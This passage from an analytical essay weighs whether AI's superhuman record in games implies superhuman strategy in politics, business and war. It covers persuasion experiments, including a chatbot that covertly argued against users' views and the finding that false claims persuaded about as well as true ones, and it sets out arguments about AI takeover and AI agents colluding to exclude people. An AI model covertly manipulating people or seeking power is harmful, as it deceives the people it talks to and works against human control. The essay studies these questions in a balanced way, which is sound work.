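Developers also can't simply combine the methods behind these separate successes. Libratus's safe search works by limiting what the opponent can win, which protects a program only when there are two opposed sides. Ataraxos's search takes more than a second per move, which is too slow for a real-time game. Nobody has shown a method that reaches superhuman strength against several opponents in a real-time game with hidden information.

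Chess also has six features that the table leaves out, because nearly all these games share them.

### Cheap practice

One assumption is that a program can play as many practice games as it needs, with each game using almost no resources. Ataraxos's self-play training took 208 billion moves. At three seconds a move, the free allowance in its match against Niemeijer, those moves would have taken about 20,000 years.

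Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems that allow "fast, accurate simulators". Pricing shows why a simulator needs both qualities. A company could build a fast simulator of a price war, but would have to guess how rivals and customers respond, and a program trained on the simulator would learn to beat those guesses. The company could get accurate answers by changing real prices, but only a few times a year.

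Among programs that learned by practising, Ace and the racing drones come closest to dropping this assumption. Their simulators were inaccurate but took little compute to run, and a few real flights or matches were enough to correct them. The language models that Duffy and colleagues tested at Diplomacy had no special training for the game, but nobody has measured them against good human players.

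### A score that software can work out

Software can determine who has won a game of chess by applying the rules to the final position. That lets a program learn from millions of games without a person judging them. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal from the player, but software still scores the player against that goal.

Many real contests have no such score. Two companies can each leave a negotiation believing they did better, and either may have changed its mind during it about what it wanted. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) separates checkable tasks from "fuzzy" ones, whose results are hard to evaluate. Tadepalli says the critical question is whether AI progress on checkable tasks will carry over to fuzzy ones. The nearest attempt at a contest without an automatic score is the persuasion experiment, in which people's own answers determine the result.

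### A closed list of moves

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in every position. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, but StarCraft II also fixed which actions were possible and what each one did. A negotiator, by contrast, can write any sentence, and the effect of that sentence depends on who reads it.

Cicero, the nearest attempt in a game, wrote free text but planned by choosing among sets of orders, which form a closed list. A language model put the chosen orders into words, and the planner helped filter out messages that would have hurt Cicero's position. Bakhtin and colleagues considered broader plans for messages, such as plans that set the tone or covered a third player's moves. These would have been harder to label in the human games and harder for the planner to select, and they might have required messages unlike any in the language model's training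 data. Without them, Cicero had little control over when to ask a question, explain itself or reveal something useful.

Cicero drops the closed list of actions during play, but it learned how people talk about their orders from 12.9 million human messages instead of from practice. It also reached only human level. Its messages could not move units, so it could benefit from talking only through orders that the rules defined.

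### A fixed set of players

The players in a chess game and their interests stay the same from start to finish. In a price war, a new firm can enter, two rivals can merge, or a regulator can step in. Of the games here, Diplomacy comes closest to this. Alliances shift from turn to turn and players drop out when they lose their last units, but nobody can join.

Programs are often built for a fixed number of players. Pluribus played different line-ups of professionals, but always at a six-player table. Sokota and colleagues built a separate version of Ataraxos for each Hanabi team size, from two to five players.

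Games also require people to take part. A chess player who walks away from the board loses, but a customer can leave a sales pitch without losing any money.

### Rules that hold from training to play

No program is known to have stayed superhuman when a rule changed without warning partway through a game. Chess programs play their matches under the rules they trained on. KataGo and OpenAI Five coped with rule changes, but only because their developers had prepared for the change or modified the program. A person told of a new rule mid-match can start planning around it at once, while a trained network keeps evaluating positions under the old one.

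### Nothing at stake outside the game

A chess program needs to optimize only for the game's payoffs, because nothing carries over once the game ends. In most real contests, the same parties meet again, and what they did last time affects how others treat them.

This can reverse the right choice. Suppose breaking a promise gains a player *g* in the present game and costs *l* in each later game with the same people, and the probability of another game is always *δ*. On average *δ* / (1 − *δ*) more games will follow, so breaking the promise pays only if

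*g* > *l* · *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

If *g* is 5 percentage points, *l* is 1 point and *δ* is 0.9, the later losses add up to 9 points. The player should keep the promise, although a program that evaluated only the present game would break it.

Cicero played 40 games in one league, but players could not see one another's usernames during games, so its opponents had little way to hold a betrayal in one game against it in later games. The test format therefore removed consequences that make promises matter elsewhere.

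### Persuading strangers

Persuasion is the hardest case for the view that superhuman strength depends on these assumptions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

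In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a policy proposal for the UK on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a model or a person, without learning which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured every effect against that group. The models moved opinion by about 13 points:

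| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

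The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

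In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model raised it by 21 pence.

Speed accounts for much of the lead. The models wrote 294 words a message with almost no delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% range of −1.7 to 1.6. StarCraft players had also objected to AlphaStar's speed, but here the researchers tested the objection directly. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups of persuaders, those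 who made more claims moved opinion further. False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

The models are therefore superhuman at persuading strangers by text if each side may write at its own speed, and human-level otherwise. The superhuman result covers only the people tested. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might someone the listener already trusts.

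The experiments do without a closed list of moves, an automatic score and practice in a simulator. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't train the models for the task. They gave them instructions based on earlier research into what persuades people, and the models had learned language from human writing. Human data again took the place of practice. Holding a 14-minute conversation for each of Ataraxos's 163 million training games would cost about £460 million at the £12 an hour that participants earned.

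But persuasion of this kind is hardly a strategic contest. The listener isn't trying to beat the persuader, and the AI and the debaters never faced each other. They tried to persuade different people, and the researchers compared their average results. A closer test would have an AI and a debater argue opposite sides to the same listener and respond to each other.

### People who have not agreed to listen

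Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those from the first three experiments who answered, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI therefore kept a small lead in changing opinions. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

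The effect of AI persuasion also depends on people staying for the whole conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

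Both studies found that an open conversation can change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues took that conversation for granted by paying people to have it, while the covert chatbot had to wait for its chance. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an argument. Their result doesn't show that AI is a weak persuader, though, because the covert chatbot also had to hide its purpose, and the study didn't test human persuaders under the same constraints.

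Tadepalli goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could now use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says only that real influence may be harder to achieve than success in experiments. The lack of evidence is hard to interpret. Few people would notice or report that a chatbot had changed their mind, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

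Outside an experiment, an AI persuader has no fixed set of players who must take part, and it competes with everything else a person reads and hears. No study has compared the best AI with the best human persuaders under those conditions.

### Hacking contests and mathematics

Hacking contests are scored automatically, but they have no closed list of moves. In the usual format, called capture the flag, a team breaks into software prepared for the contest to find a hidden string of characters. The team can try anything a computer will accept, and finding the string proves that it succeeded.

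*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a contest from November 2025 in which teams with and without AI attempted the same 36 challenges. The best human team solved all 36 and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, though the leading AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence of their present strength. Such a contest is also a poor test of strategy, regardless of when it is held, because the challenges don't adapt to what the teams do and one team's success hardly changes what another should do. A contest against people actively defending a network would be strategic.

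Computer-checked mathematics is a clearer case of the same kind. In Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof, a step may introduce any definition or construction that the author can express, so nobody could list the possible steps in advance. The checker nevertheless accepts or rejects each proof by fixed rules. A step often replaces one goal with several smaller ones, all of which need proof. If *V* is 1 for a goal that has a proof and 0 for one that doesn't, then

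*V*(*goal*) = max over steps of min over the resulting subgoals of *V*(*subgoal*)

This has the same form as the equation for perfect play in chess, with subgoals in place of the opponent's replies. DeepMind used this similarity in AlphaProof (2024), which adapted AlphaZero's method to Lean and solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and software has checked the proofs.

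The resemblance to chess is only formal, because no opponent chooses the subgoals to make the proof fail. Mathematics is not a strategic contest, but it shows that a program can go beyond the best human work without a closed list of moves. The program still had the other advantages of chess programs, including practice that was easy to generate and an exact check on the results. Someone still has to decide which theorem is worth proving and make sure the Lean version states it correctly, because the checker can do neither.

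## What the record implies for strategy outside games

Mathematics has no opponent, but politics, business and war do. Some people who expect AI to become superhuman in those contests draw on its record in games. Set out in full, their argument has three premises:

1. AI has overtaken people in one game after another as researchers dropped the assumptions of chess.
2. Politics, business and war differ from those games only in dropping more assumptions of the same kind.
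3. AI will learn to do without the remaining assumptions, as it did without the earlier ones.

### Who argues from chess

The best-known argument from chess engines to strategy outside games is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they point out that we can be sure Stockfish will beat any human at chess without knowing which moves it will play. They think we can be equally sure that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, without knowing how.

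We are sure Stockfish would beat a person because engines have beaten people in a great many games under fixed rules. There is no similar record for conflicts between AI and humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on games to show that superintelligence is possible, so someone could reject the argument from games and still accept their book. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, lists their grounds: companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI could speed up AI research, and no law of physics forbids it. They define superintelligence as better than every human at almost every mental task, so superhuman strategy is part of their starting point.

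*Just how good are modern chess computers* relies more directly on the record. By 1989 several grandmasters had lost to engines. Deep Blue beat the world champion eight years later, and about ten years after that engines were completely dominant. The essay suggests that general AI is now where chess engines were in 1989. But chess programmers could track their progress with ratings based on thousands of games. Statecraft has no such ratings, so it is hard to tell what stage general AI has reached in it.

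### What AI has actually overtaken

Fewer of these systems are superhuman than the argument implies. AlphaStar, Cicero and Ace reached only human level, and OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2. All the superhuman game programs except Pluribus play games with two opposed sides. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, but players in that game can do little to help one another. Politicians and companies, by contrast, usually face several rivals and need allies.

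This objection weakens the first premise but doesn't reverse it. DeepMind largely stopped improving AlphaStar in 2019, and nobody is known to have tested current models at full Diplomacy against strong human players. Both are missing tests, which are much weaker evidence against AI than failed ones.

### Long plans in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue against the premise that real strategy is like a harder game. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much else, but doubt that it will gain much from "three-dimensional chess", meaning long plans too intricate for people to follow.

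Their reason is that small unforeseen events add up, so errors grow the further ahead anyone predicts, until the best forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Weather forecasting has this problem, and its largest computer models are most useful for predictions days or weeks ahead.

A simple model shows how severe the limit could be. Suppose a forecaster starts with an error of size *e*, the error doubles every *d* months, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*. The forecast then lasts for

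*d* · log₂(*E* / *e*)

months. If errors double every two months, a forecaster who starts with a thousand times less error can see only about 20 months further ahead. Nobody has measured such a doubling time for politics or business, and it may not be constant, but in any system of this kind huge gains in accuracy extend the forecast only modestly.

Barak and Edelman also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, who earned about a third as much. They argue that if raw information processing were the key to leading a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%.

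These scores are weak evidence about AI. They rise with company size, from 0.4 for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for the largest, so ability may help after all. We can also infer little from differences among people about a system far outside the human range.

The game record can't settle the matter either. Programs have coped with luck in backgammon and poker, but the odds in those games are known. Barak and Edelman count winning a game of chess as a short-term goal and raising a company's value over a decade as a long-term one. By that standard every game here is short-term, even Dota 2, where a game involves thousands of decisions but takes only about 45 minutes.

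### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection to the same premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. In chess the two are hard to tell apart, because both players start with the same pieces and the better player usually wins. Outside games, people and organisations start with very unequal resources.

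Timothy B. Lee applies this to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He argues that an AI that wanted to take over would start far behind governments and large companies. His examples are Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, who helped the Allies win the Second World War but didn't gain much political power, because only governments could supply the resources to use their ideas.

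The handicap match in Go shows that a head start can cancel out superhuman skill. KataGo is far stronger than Shin Jin-seo on equal terms, but Shin won the series with two extra stones and more time to think. Nobody knows how large a head start people would need against a superhuman strategist in politics.

Lee's objection is strongest against an AI acting alone. A government that follows an AI's advice supplies the soldiers, money and legal authority itself. The distinction between capability and power therefore gives more reason to doubt an AI takeover than to doubt that AI will produce the best strategies.

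Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether AI will be much more capable than people at such tasks. They argue that machines beat people at chess mainly because they calculate faster, and that speed matters in few other areas. Some error is unavoidable in many real tasks, and they think people are already close to the minimum. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

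AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason to think human performance is the limit. It argues that people in 1980 would have taken professional pundits to be the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of them did better still. This history is a good reason to distrust any claim that people have reached the limit, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. AI Futures Project concedes that in forecasting there may not be much.

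The persuasion experiments are relevant to this dispute, but they don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Claude raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, but donors were giving away part of a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus because they considered the sacrifice too small. The experiments do count against their view that speed seldom matters, because the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at their pace.

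Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and essay do not cover war. They exclude military AI because much of it is classified and because they think it needs a separate analysis.

### People with AI on their side

In a real contest, people can also use AI. Lee observes that anyone can avoid a humiliating loss to a chess engine by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends, which should win about half the points. Barak and Edelman compare a company whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers with a company made up entirely of AI. They expect the all-AI company to have little or no advantage, because AI would contribute most through work that people can check immediately, such as a design or a piece of software.

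Chess suggests that such partnerships may not last. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and engines consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* suggests why. A chess master turns down a weak player's offer to team up, doubting that the man could give him any good advice. Another character adds that explaining a problem to the weak player would take the master longer than solving it.

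If strategy went the same way, people could still compete by doing whatever their AI advised, but the AI would then be the better strategist, which is the conclusion of the argument from games. People would lose control only if their own AI worked against them. Kraus suggests that billions of competing AI agents could stop any one system from taking over, while Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents might cooperate and exclude people. Games between two opposed sides don't show which is more likely.

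### Will the remaining assumptions fall?

The record is the most direct objection to the premise that AI will become superhuman at strategy outside games. Every superhuman game player had easy access to practice and a score that software could compute. Another hundred successes of that kind would still be little evidence about contests that have neither.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how much progress slows without easy practice by comparing AlphaZero, which learned in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades. Developers had to make the cars safer before letting them practise in harder conditions.

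Barak and Edelman add that a program learns very little if it gets a reward only at the end of a long plan. If each step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 5%, a program completes a 20-step plan 36% of the time, but a 200-step plan only once in about 28,500 attempts. AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do in real life.

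Developers of game-playing programs have found ways to handle delayed feedback. OpenAI Five received rewards for progress during a game, and the Generals.io program began training with the two generals close together. But both methods relied on a simulator, and OpenAI also needed to know what counted as progress. A government planning a ten-year policy has no simulator it can trust, and it may find out only at the end which early results were good signs.

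One reply from defenders of the argument is that costs have fallen steeply, as Ataraxos showed in Stratego. But lower costs help only where someone can build an accurate simulator, because cheaper chips don't shorten real events such as election campaigns.

General-purpose models are better evidence for the premise. Nobody trained the models in the persuasion experiments to persuade, and leading models can now work out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 as they play. They no longer need a separate simulator for each new task. But ARC-AGI-3's games have no opponent, and the models in the persuasion experiments never competed for the same listener. Neither result shows that a model can outwit a capable rival without practising the contest first.

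AI Futures Project argues that AI may also come to need less practice. It notes that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so learning to drive need not take two decades. Teenagers have already spent years learning how objects and people move, but a general model has a comparable head start from human writing. Programs that learn by self-play still need far more practice. Even Ataraxos, which was far more economical than DeepNash, needed 163 million games.

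Slow practice may also delay superhuman performance without preventing it. Waymo reports that its driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison isn't with the best drivers, and other road users are rarely trying to make a car crash. Even so, the cars improved through years of expensive experience on real roads, which is closer to how an AI would have to learn business strategy than anything in the game record.

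### How much better AI would need to be

An AI strategist could matter even if it didn't dominate people the way chess engines do. A character in Yudkowsky's story doubts that a powerful AI would have to win every contest against every human to take over the world. In a discussion of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, one commenter makes the same point, that being dominant doesn't require being perfect.

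Poker shows how a small advantage can add up. The typical swing from luck in a single hand was roughly a hundred times Libratus's average gain, but after 120,000 hands Libratus was far ahead. In general, a side that wins 55% of independent contests has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 of them and a 99.9% chance after 1,000.

A small advantage is therefore worth most to organisations that make thousands of similar decisions, such as traders or advertisers. It is worth much less in a war or a merger, which may happen only once and leave the loser no chance to recover. So Barak and Edelman's argument about noise is stronger for rare, decisive choices than for routine ones.

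Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI no smarter than a human genius could defeat humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. This argument depends on speed and numbers, so it doesn't require the AI to find better moves than people can. The persuasion experiments support the claim about speed, at least for text conversations.

### Results that would change the assessment

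Several tests could change a fair-minded reader's mind in either direction. Barak and Edelman themselves call for research on how noise affects learning programs of different sizes.

| Test | Result that would support the argument | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Full Diplomacy against leading players who know which player is the AI | A general model wins a long series without practising in a simulator | The best models keep losing after a serious effort to improve them |
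| Geopolitical forecasts, compared with those of trained human teams | AI keeps a clear lead on questions several years ahead | Any lead disappears as the questions look further ahead |
| Games in which researchers can adjust the noise | Larger models keep their advantage as noise increases | Small models do about as well as large ones |
| Matched companies, one run by AI and one by people with AI tools | The AI-run companies do better over several years | The companies do equally well, or the human-run ones do better |

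The Diplomacy test would show whether AI can deal with allies and manage without practice that is easy to get. The forecasting and noise tests would help show whether real strategy resembles the games AI has already mastered. Only the comparison of companies would test strategy outside games directly, and it would be slow and expensive. If the AI-run company did better in 70% of pairs, researchers would need about 37 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it did better in only 55%, they would need about 620 pairs and would have to follow them all for years.
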